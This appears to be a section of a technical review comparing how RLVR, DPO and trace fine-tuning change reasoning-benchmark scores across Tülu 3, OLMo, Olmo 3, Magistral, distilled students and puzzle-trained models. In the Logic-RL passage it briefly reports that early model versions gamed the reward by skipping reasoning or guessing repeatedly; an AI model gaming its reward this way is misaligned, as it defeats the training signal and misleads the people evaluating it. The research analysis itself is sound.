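| Model | Test | Instruction tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
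| Tülu 3 70B | DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

At 8B, DPO added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics, where RLVR added 2.4. At 70B, all the training after instruction tuning added 9.3 points on MATH and 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and they think formatting is the main cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but DeepMind Mathematics doesn't. The tuned models wrote LaTeX anyway, which interfered with their working and with the automatic extraction of their answers. If they are right about formatting, DeepMind Mathematics understates what the models had learned, and MATH probably overstates it. Whatever the cause, preference tuning's lead over RLVR at 8B appears on GSM8K and MATH but not on the only held-out maths test.

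The choice of checkpoint also favours the later stage. During RLVR, the team tested the 8B model every 100 steps and the 70B model every 40, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the development tests. For the 8B model, that was the one with the best combination of scores on MATH and IFEval, a test of following instructions. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The 70B model's 0.7-point gain on MATH could therefore come entirely from this selection, but the 7.4-point gain at 405B could not.

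RLVR in Tülu 3 also differed from the reasoning training that followed in 2025. It limited answers during training to 2,048 tokens, and to 1,024 in the 405B run. Long reasoning traces would not have fit, so the scores measure the effect of rewarding correctness on short worked solutions and have little bearing on long traces.

### OLMo 2

In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to four of Ai2's own base models. The table again gives scores after instruction tuning, after DPO and after RLVR.

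| Model size | MATH | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13.2 / 14.1 / 20.7 | 52.1 / 59.0 / 68.3 | 32.8 / 33.0 / 35.0 |
| 7 billion | 25.3 / 30.3 / 32.5 | 74.6 / 82.6 / 85.1 | 49.6 / 51.1 / 51.4 |
| 13 billion | 29.5 / 35.2 / 39.2 | 76.3 / 82.3 / 87.4 | 59.9 / 61.4 / 63.0 |
| 32 billion | 35.9 / 46.8 / 49.7 | 78.4 / 85.7 / 87.6 | 69.7 / 70.2 / 70.6 |

RLVR raised both maths scores at every size, so its effect looks more dependable than it did in Tülu 3. DPO raised them more than RLVR did in the three larger models, but in the 1B model DPO added 0.9 points on MATH and RLVR added 6.6.

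From the smallest model to the largest, RLVR added 6.6, 2.2, 4.0 and 2.9 points on MATH, which gives no sign that it helps larger models more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the 1B and 32B models were trained with GRPO and the other two with PPO.

The 13B model also had three rounds of RLVR. After the first, Walsh and colleagues noticed that its GSM8K and MATH scores were lower than those of an earlier development model. They ran a second round on GSM8K's training problems, then a third on MATH's, and released the result. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes the effect of RLVR harder to measure, because they decided to continue after looking at scores on the same benchmarks they later reported. If the first round had gone well, they would presumably have stopped there, and the reported RLVR scores would have come from one round instead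 of three.

Before any tuning began, Walsh and colleagues had also put GSM8K's training set into these models' mid-training data, along with 7,924 synthetic examples made by changing the numbers in its problems and about 6.5 billion tokens of rewritten problems in the same style. In a trial with a pretrained 7B model, 576 million tokens of mid-training, about a third of them maths, raised the score on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 63.5%. None of the later stages in the table comes close to that 35-point gain. RLVR thus added the last few points on a kind of problem that the base model had already been trained on heavily.

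### Olmo 3 Think

Ai2 switched to long reasoning traces with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model directly on about 2.25 million examples with reasoning traces, including about 750,000 maths problems from OpenThoughts. The reasoning stage therefore starts with the first fine-tuning step, and the first column below shows scores for a model that already reasons at length. The team released one version of the 32B model after 750 steps of RLVR, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

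| Test | Trace fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

MATH scores were already at their ceiling. On AIME 2025, DPO added 4.5 points and the first 750 steps of RLVR added 1.8, which is about half a question on a 30-question test. In the first release, DPO therefore appeared to improve competition maths more than RLVR did, but the next 1,550 steps of RLVR added another 5.6 points and reversed that. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they had run out of computing time, and noted that performance had not fully levelled off. The measured gain from RLVR therefore depends partly on how much computing time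 was available.

ZebraLogic scores followed nearly the same pattern, rising 4.0 points with DPO, 1.5 with the shorter run and 4.1 with its continuation. This result is more interesting than the maths result because none of the RLVR training sources consists of logic-grid puzzles like ZebraLogic's, although OMEGA contributed a few puzzles of other kinds. It suggests that some of the model's gains from maths and code carried over to deduction. The same training produced no lasting gain on BIG-Bench Hard, where the final score was 0.2 points below the starting score.

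The OMEGA score rose 5.4 points in the first 750 steps, more than the score on any other test in the table. About half of the roughly 30,000 maths prompts in the RLVR mix came from OMEGA's own training set, so the model had trained on problems very similar to the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues halved the number of problems from several templates that were especially hard for the model, but some of the gain must still come from familiarity with the templates.

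The 7B version of the model followed the same stages, with less regular results.

| Test | Trace fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |

RLVR lowered this model's score on AIME 2024 by 3.0 points and raised its score on AIME 2025, another edition of the same exam, by 1.9 points. Whether RLVR helped on AIME therefore depends on the year, even though each score is an average over repeated runs. Scores on ZebraLogic and OMEGA, which have many more questions, both rose clearly.

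The names of two Olmo 3 stages are slightly misleading. The DPO stage paired strong Qwen traces with weak ones instead of using anyone's recorded preferences. In the RLVR stage, about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts were general chat without verifiable answers, and another language model scored the responses.

Longer answers probably explain little of what RLVR added to the Think models. Trace fine-tuning had already taught them to write up to the limit of 32,768 tokens, and during the 7B model's RLVR run, average answer length dipped slightly and then grew slowly.

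### Olmo 3 Instruct

Ettinger and colleagues also made chat models, Olmo 3 Instruct, from the same base models. These answer without first writing a trace. They also went through fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and the DPO data favoured concise answers. At 32B, the effect of RLVR on Instruct can be compared directly with its effect on Think, using the longer Think run.

| Test | Instruct: instruction tuning | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RLVR | RLVR gain, Instruct | RLVR gain, Think |
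|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | +6.8 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | +32.6 | +4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | +34.6 | +7.4 |
| OMEGA | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 | +8.9 | +8.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | +10.6 | +5.6 |

RLVR raised the Instruct model's AIME 2025 score by 34.6 points and the Think model's by 7.4, although both came from the same institute and base model. Part of the difference is that the Instruct model had more room to improve. Before RLVR, it failed 76.7% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the Think model. RLVR removed 45% of the Instruct model's failures and 25% of the Think model's, a much smaller contrast. The Instruct run also had about 64,000 maths prompts, roughly twice as many as the Think run.

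Outside AIME, the results follow the earlier pattern from Tülu 3. DPO raised the Instruct model's scores on MATH, OMEGA, BIG-Bench Hard and ZebraLogic by more than RLVR did, and on ZebraLogic by about twice as much. RLVR added more only on the hardest competition maths. The results for the 7B Instruct model are similar. RLVR added 20.8 points on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8 for DPO, but only 4.5 on ZebraLogic, compared with 10.4 for DPO. On AIME 2025 the two stages added nearly the same amount, 12.1 and 13.2 points.

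The largest difference in the Olmo 3 results is between the two kinds of fine-tuning. After this first step, and before any RLVR, the Think model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, while the Instruct model, which has the same base, scored 8.2%. The Think model was fine-tuned on long traces, but the whole 58-point gap can't be attributed to them because the two data sets also differ in their problems, their size and the models that wrote the answers.

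The Instruct model may itself have had reasoning training. In a trial at 7B, Ettinger and colleagues compared instruction tuning straight from the base model with instruction tuning after a round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The second method scored higher, with 65.9 instead of 60.3 on MATH and 12.2 instead of 8.6 on OMEGA. The released Instruct models were probably trained this way. If so, the model that scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 had already been trained to write long traces and then to stop writing them, and some of the 34.6 points gained from RLVR may come from recovering a skill it already had. By the end of training, the gap between Think and Instruct had narrowed from 58 points to 20.

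### Chat models retrained to reason

In the Ai2 families, the reasoning stage is one part of a training process that starts from a base model. Other developers have applied reasoning training to a finished chat model, which tests more directly what the stage adds to an assistant that already works.

*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone, using no traces from other reasoning models. The paper reports that this stage maintained or improved instruction following and the use of external functions, so the starting checkpoint was evidently already tuned. Magistral Medium gained "nearly 50%" on AIME 2024, meaning nearly 50 percentage points of pass@1. It scores 90% when the most common of many answers to each question is counted, but that score isn't comparable to the starting model's pass@1.

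RLVR added less than a point on MATH for Tülu 3 70B and almost 50 points on AIME for Magistral Medium. The tests were different, and so was nearly everything about the training. Mistral's team dropped the KL penalty, reasoning that the model drifts far from its starting point anyway and that the penalty takes a lot of compute. During training, the model was told it could think for as long as it wanted, and the reward fell only slightly when an answer approached the length limit. An answer in the wrong format scored 0, a well-formatted wrong answer scored 0.1, and a correct answer scored 1.0, with a further 0.1 for staying in the user's language.

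The team also chose its problems much more carefully. It began with 699,000 maths problems and kept the 501,000 that were complete and had answers a program could check. An older Mistral model tried each problem 16 times, and the team discarded those it never solved and those it solved most of the time. This left problems on which a group of answers usually contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn. Because the older model was too weak to distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones, the team trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the surviving problems and used it to grade the whole collection again. The team also removed problems where most of the model's answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, since the reference was then probably wrong. After all the filtering, 38,000 problems remained. Tülu 3, by comparison, used the GSM8K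 and MATH training sets as they were, and its 70B model already solved more than nine in ten of GSM8K's test questions.

The before-and-after scores can't show which of these choices mattered most. Together, the choices make the Tülu 3 results seem a poor guide to how much RLVR can improve a chat model when developers give it suitable problems and let it write at length.

Trace fine-tuning is the other way to convert a chat model. DeepSeek used it to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Microsoft used it to make Phi-4-reasoning from its chat model Phi-4. Two smaller models, OpenThinker3-7B and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, both started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and were trained on traces from stronger models, without reinforcement learning. These two conversions are easier to assess because Ettinger and colleagues tested both models and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct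 in the same way, as comparisons for Olmo 3.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.0 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 67.7 | 77.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.3 | 57.2 | 73.1 |
| OMEGA | 13.7 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68.8 | 77.1 | 81.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 10.7 | 34.9 | 22.4 |

The gains of 51 and 67 points on AIME 2025 are far too large to come from noise or the choice of checkpoint. A model can therefore improve this much without being trained by reinforcement learning itself, although the teacher models had been trained extensively that way.

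Logic scores improved less than maths scores, and the two did not rise together. The Nemotron model scores 16 points higher than OpenThinker3 on AIME 2025 but 12.5 points lower on ZebraLogic. It may be worse at deduction, or the answer format may be the problem. Ettinger and colleagues' version of ZebraLogic requires the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a model trained mainly on maths, code and science may solve the puzzle but format the solution incorrectly. In either case, a high AIME score is a poor predictor of a model's score on logic puzzles.

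All of these comparisons are between a model that answers briefly and one that writes a long trace first. Ettinger and colleagues also compared Qwen3 32B with its reasoning trace switched on and off, which shows how much the trace can matter when the weights stay the same.

| Test | Qwen3 32B, trace off | Qwen3 32B, trace on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.3 | 70.9 |
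| OMEGA | 23.4 | 47.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 28.4 | 88.3 |

Switching Qwen3 to thinking mode raises its score by 53 points on AIME 2024, slightly more than the whole gain from Mistral Medium 3 to Magistral Medium, and by 60 points on ZebraLogic. A gain of 50 points can therefore come from a model writing out much more of its working, with no change to its weights. Qwen3 still had to learn in training how to use a long trace. Allowing every model the same 32,768 tokens, as Ettinger and colleagues did, doesn't remove the effect of length, because a chat model that has never learned to write long traces will usually stop long before the limit.

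## Experiments that hold the teacher, the problems or the compute fixed

OpenThinker3-7B's 51-point lead on AIME 2025 over the chat model it was fine-tuned from has at least three possible causes. It was trained on solutions by a stronger model, it was trained on a large set of new problems, and it learned to write much longer answers. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning measures only the combined effect.

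To separate them, researchers can, for example, have one teacher solve the clips problem twice, once briefly and once at length, and train one copy of a student on each solution. This keeps the teacher and the problem the same for both copies. To control for length at test time, researchers give both models the same number of tokens. To rule out practice on familiar maths, they can train a model on puzzles that contain no maths and then test it on maths.

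### One teacher, two kinds of answer

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, ran the two-answer experiment on a large scale. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a larger relative of Qwen3 32B. It answered 1.6 million prompts twice, once with its reasoning trace on and once with it off. About 1.3 million of the prompts were general, covering knowledge, common sense, code and some maths, and 300,000 were maths only. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They learned only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning.

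The direct answers usually contained some working. For example, one problem was to count the integer solutions of $xyz = 2003$. Since 2003 is prime, one of the numbers must be ±2003 and the other two must be ±1, with an even number of minus signs. There are three positions for ±2003 and four choices of signs, which gives $3 \times 4 = 12$ solutions. The teacher reached 12 in 2,806 characters with the trace off and in 26,747 with it on. The experiment therefore compares long working with short working, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had compared written solutions with bare answers.

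Boizard and colleagues tested the students on six maths benchmarks and six general ones. Three in each group were multiple-choice and three were open-ended. The open-ended maths benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. A large language model judged whether each answer was right, because small students often format their answers too badly for a simple program to read. Three judge models gave scores within about two points of one another.

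Students trained on traces did clearly better than those trained on direct answers in three of the four groups. After training on the general prompts, a 3B student trained on traces matched or came close to a 14B student trained on direct answers, both on maths and on open-ended general questions. In the fourth group, general multiple-choice questions such as choosing which of two words fits a blank, the gains from traces were small or inconsistent, and students under 1.5B did about as well without them.

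Training on the maths prompts alone made the student's size matter more. On maths tests, students of about 1.5B and above did better with traces than with direct answers. On general tests, traces were better only from 7B (multiple-choice) or 14B (open-ended). When Boizard and colleagues trained the 0.5B student on general data and then on maths traces, all its scores fell. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier finding that models of 3B or less learn poorly from long traces, and that mixing short and long ones helps. The threshold in Boizard and colleagues' maths results is somewhat lower, at about 1.5B.

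Boizard and colleagues also varied the share of prompts answered with traces. Training on direct answers first and traces afterwards did not improve accuracy over training on traces alone, except for the 0.5B student on general multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the two together was less stable. With 25% to 50% traces, students beat the direct-answer baseline on maths with fairly short answers, but once traces made up more than half of the data, the students abruptly switched to long ones. As the share of traces rose, accuracy levelled off on multiple-choice tests but kept rising on open-ended maths.

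This is the best evidence so far that the form of the answer matters when the teacher and prompts stay the same. It doesn't quite isolate the form, because a teacher is also right more often when it writes a trace, as the scores for Qwen3 32B showed. The students that learned from traces probably saw more correct final answers as well as longer working. Training both groups only on problems the teacher solved both with and without a trace would remove that difference, but it would also exclude many of the hardest problems.

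### What the traces cost

The two groups of students saw the same number of prompts but very different amounts of text. In the $xyz$ example, the trace version is more than nine times as long, so training on it takes about as much compute as training on nine direct ones. Boizard and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against compute and looked for the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model in the study beats on both compute and accuracy.

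The direct-answer students were on the frontier of score against training compute in every group of tasks. Students trained only on traces never reached it. Students trained on mixtures with 25%, 50% or 75% traces reached it at larger sizes, because they kept much of the gain for less compute. So for anyone with a small model and a fixed training budget, moving to a larger model trained on direct answers usually took less compute to get a better score.

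The result is similar for inference compute. Traces raised it about sevenfold on open-ended tasks and ten- to fifteenfold on general multiple-choice ones. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if a direct answer from a 3B model takes 3 units, the same model with a trace takes about 21, and a 14B model giving a direct answer of the same length as the 3B model's takes 14. The small reasoning model matches the large direct one in accuracy but uses about 50% more compute, though it needs less memory.

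Using a larger direct-answer model instead of reasoning traces stops working once extra size no longer improves the results. In the study, direct-answer students levelled off at smaller sizes than reasoning students, which approached the frontier above 7B parameters. Boizard and colleagues expect traces to become the better use of compute beyond that size, but this is an extrapolation because their largest student had 14 billion parameters.

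Boizard and colleagues found that cutting long traces short did not make reasoning more compute-efficient, because accuracy fell substantially. Longer answers were more often wrong, but hard problems cause both the length and the errors, and some problems need the extra tokens. Raising the limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens improved some of the maths scores, even though the students had never trained on anything that long.

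### More samples for the instruction-tuned model

An instruction-tuned model can also spend extra tokens by answering the same question many times and taking a vote. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models, given up to 256 samples per question, with reasoning models on maths, science and code. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the Instruct model. The Instruct model improved with more samples but levelled off below the reasoning model, even with about ten times as much compute. It was competitive only when very little compute was allowed.

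Voting improves the score on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common answer and lowers it on the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but in a vote over 256 samples the common wrong answer beats the right one about 97% of the time. Once the winning answer to each problem has stabilised, more samples don't change the score. The plateau therefore shows that voting can't replace the training, but it doesn't show whether the chat model had the right answer somewhere among its 256 attempts.

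Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had built the ability into the weights. For this pair, that is true only of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, because the 70B student learned by imitating it.

### Reasoning models that skip the trace

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in the reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to its written solution. To compare the model with and without its own reasoning at equal length, they set a token limit and made it give its final answer as soon as it reached that limit.

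The clearest case is AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions from a contest that students take to qualify for AIME. With a limit of 700 tokens per answer, the model scored 28.9% with its trace and 51.3% without. If every answer runs to the limit, the model uses about 2,400 tokens per correct answer with the trace and 1,400 without. This is probably because the model is often still exploring after 700 tokens and has to guess, whereas without the trace it can spend all 700 on an orderly solution.

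The advantage of skipping the trace shrinks as the token limit rises. On most tests, skipping the trace was better below about 3,000 tokens, but using it was better for a single answer at around 3,500. With a majority vote over several samples, the two modes tied at 77.5% on AMC 2023 with 2,400 tokens per answer. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens, skipping the trace was ahead by one question on each. With no limit, the full trace gave better single answers on every test except two sets of formal proofs, where skipping it did equally well with less than a third of the tokens.

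Ma and colleagues also report that the model without its trace scored 55.8% on olympiad maths when it sampled many answers in parallel, against 54.1% for a single full trace. The parallel approach had a ninth of the latency, but latency counts only the longest of the parallel answers, so the approach could well use more tokens in total.

These results seem to conflict with another test by Wang and colleagues, who cut reasoning models off mid-trace and saw scores fall to the level of ordinary chat models. The difference is that Wang and colleagues then asked for an immediate answer, while Ma and colleagues let the model write out a worked solution first. The 28.9% on AMC 2023 also came from cutting a trace short.

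Even without its trace, the model solved many more AIME problems than Qwen-32B-Instruct, so trace fine-tuning had improved more than the exploratory text. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek built the student from Qwen-32B, not from the Instruct version. The extra sentence also doesn't reliably prevent reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that reasoning models often continue to reason after an instruction to skip it. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that on MATH-500 the trace brought a notable benefit only on the hard problems.

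### Training on logic puzzles alone

A model that trains on maths problems and then does better at maths may have learned only that kind of problem. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by training only on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, which would make the whole statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight.

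A program can generate such puzzles with any number of people, along with the answer to each. Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model, and trained it by RLVR on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and an unreadable one lost 2. Following the required format earned another point, and breaking it lost one. They tightened the format rules over time because early versions of the model earned reward while skipping the reasoning or guessing repeatedly.

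| People in the puzzle | Before RLVR (%) | After RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 40 | 99 |
| 4 | 25 | 94 |
| 5 | 11 | 92 |
| 6 | 6 | 91 |
| 7 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 | 1 | 67 |

The last row matters most. The model had never seen an eight-person puzzle in training, and each has 256 possible answers, so guessing or remembered solutions can't explain the 67% accuracy. However, these puzzles belong to the same family as the training puzzles, and the same program made both.

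The bolder result is transfer to maths, where Xie and colleagues report relative gains of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on AMC problems. A 125% gain means that a model that had solved 4 AIME problems would now solve 9. The training set contained no maths, so practice on similar problems can't explain the gains, but longer answers might, because the model's answers had grown from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Xie and colleagues argue that length was not the cause. They trained two models from the same start. One improved while its answers got slightly shorter, and the other wrote longer and longer answers without improving. But the two runs also differed in settings and puzzle difficulty. The runs show that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better puzzle scores, but they don't measure how much length contributed to the AIME gains.

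*Logic-RL* also contains a comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the same puzzles. For the fine-tuned version, Xie and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and kept the shortest correct ones. They then altered the training puzzles slightly, for instance by changing one person's statement, and measured memorisation as

$$\text{accuracy on training puzzles} \times (1 - \text{share still solved after the change}).$$

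A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles, and still solves 80% of those after the change, scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. At the same level of memorisation, the model trained by reinforcement learning did much better on new puzzles. Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, which goes too far. Their fine-tuned model learned from its own shortest answers, with no stronger teacher and no long traces, so the experiment provides little evidence about trace fine-tuning as developers practise it.

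Later puzzle studies mostly support the finding that skill carries over to other puzzles. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on several kinds of puzzle together worked better for Sudoku and zebra puzzles, where general methods such as ruling out options are useful. Training on one kind alone worked better for knights and knaves and for magic squares. *SynLogic* (2025) used 35 kinds of logic task, and its 32B model beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 5 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

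The evidence on maths is more mixed. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes training the instruction-tuned 7B checkpoint of Olmo 3 on four kinds of grid puzzle, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. On one part of OMEGA, the best version reached 54.5%, compared with 48.5% after the puzzle fine-tuning alone. The paper attributes the gain to better searching and checking, applied to mathematics the model already knew. That is plausible, given how much maths was in Olmo 3's earlier training. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on maths. Training with symbolic solvers (programs that work out logical constraints) raised Qwen3.5-9B from 33.9% to 59.9% on 1,901 unfamiliar puzzles, but on AIME 2025 the model went only from 208 correct answers in 240 attempts to 212. Its score was already too high for a large gain, and a difference of four answers could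 easily be chance.

Puzzle training seems to help maths most when the starting model is weak at maths. A weak model may lack general habits, such as checking a result, that puzzles can teach as well as maths problems can. It may also simply gain from writing more.

### Whether students learn the teacher's way of reasoning

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises a student's scores, but the student could improve while copying little more than the teacher's manner. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether students learn more than that. The first phrase in the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy the way people walk in Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, six students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, the six matching instruction-tuned models, and DeepSeek-V3.

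The students were more accurate, mostly on deduction.

| Task | Instruction-tuned models (%) | R1's students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 83.9 | 96.4 |
| Relational reasoning | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Logical consistency | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Intuitive judgments | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Arithmetic in numbers | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Arithmetic in words | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Average | 85.7 | 90.0 |

Hu and colleagues then asked whether each model wrote more on problems that are harder for people. They correlated the logarithm of human response time on each problem with the logarithm of the number of tokens the model used. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 and averaged 0.34 for its students, lower than the 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models, so training on R1's traces seems to have made token use follow difficulty less closely. The students' pattern of token use across problems was also slightly less similar to R1's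 than the instruction-tuned models' was (0.32 against 0.39), although that difference could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that the students lengthen every answer by the same factor, whatever the problem. They infer this from the students' using about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their counterparts. But a fixed factor can't explain the change in correlation. Multiplying every token count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged, so the students would have kept the 0.53. The multiplier must therefore vary from problem to problem, in a way that has little to do with how hard people find them.

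The word "mimicry" is also too strong because a student that improves from 84% to 96% on syllogisms has learned something that helps it reason. But it doesn't seem to have learned R1's ability to stop at the right point. This is consistent with the loss used in trace fine-tuning, which doesn't penalize length.

Hu and colleagues go further and attribute human-like effort to reinforcement learning. They didn't include a small model trained by reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of other differences between R1 and its students. They also treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' starting points, which is right for the 70B Llama student but not for the 32B Qwen one. The Qwen student and the instruction-tuned Qwen model were tuned separately from the same base model, so the lower correlation can't mean that the student lost habits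 learned from instruction tuning.

### Small students and few teachers

Most of these experiments use models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, because training many versions of a large model is expensive. The effects change with model size even within that range, so they may not hold for models many times larger. The equal-compute tests include 32B and 70B models, but DeepSeek trained those once, and nobody varied their data.

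These studies also use very few teachers. Boizard and colleagues used Qwen3 for their main results and added one other teacher, a 49B Nemotron model, with students from Google's Gemma 3 family. Every student in the tests by Ma and by Hu learned from DeepSeek-R1. If R1 is unusually wordy, its students will be too, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Most of the students are also Qwen models, so habits from Qwen's pretraining could account for part of the results. The direct answers in the main study come from a teacher trained to reason, so they may be better than those an ordinary chat model would write.

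Boizard and colleagues started from base models, so their results compare two kinds of first fine-tuning. A model that has already had instruction and preference tuning could gain either more or less from reasoning traces. Their equal-compute comparison also sets longer answers against a larger model, with no control that used the extra compute for additional direct answers or preference pairs.

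## Whether the stage adds new ability or makes existing ability reliable

Most of the scores so far count one answer per problem. A gain on that measure can mean that the model now solves problems it could never solve before, or that it now nearly always solves problems it used to solve one time in ten. The difference may not matter to someone using the model, but it affects what further training can do, because a method that only makes existing ability reliable stops producing gains once the model consistently solves the problems it could already solve sometimes.

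### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

To tell the two apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Drawing exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate, so they usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

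$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over the problems. Say a model writes 16 answers to the clips problem, 2 of them end in 72, and $k$ is 4. There are 1,820 ways to choose 4 answers from 16, and 1,001 of them miss both right answers, so pass@4 is $1 - 1001/1820 = 0.45$. The more obvious formula, $1 - (1 - 2/16)^4$, gives 0.41 and comes out too low on average.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts $k$ grows. A model that solves each problem one time in ten scores 10% at $k = 1$ and 99.9% at $k = 64$. A model that solves half the problems nine times in ten, and the rest never, scores 45% at $k = 1$ and about 50% at $k = 64$. The first overtakes the second at $k = 7$. If these were one model before and after training, the training would have raised its score at $k = 1$ from 10% to 45% but left it unable to solve half of the problems.

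### Base models that caught up

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, already contained a version of this pattern. DeepSeek's researchers tested an instruction-tuned 7B model on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. Majority-vote scores rose but pass@k did not. They concluded that the training had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying capabilities. They had used a learned reward model, and only questions from the instruction-tuning data, which they thought might partly explain the result.

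Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how general the pattern was. For maths, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR directly from the base model. They used six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on the smallest benchmarks. The RLVR models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were up to 30 points ahead of their base models at $k = 1$ but behind them at the largest $k$.

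The same thing happened with code, where the starting models were an instruction-tuned Qwen model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so skipping instruction tuning doesn't explain the result.

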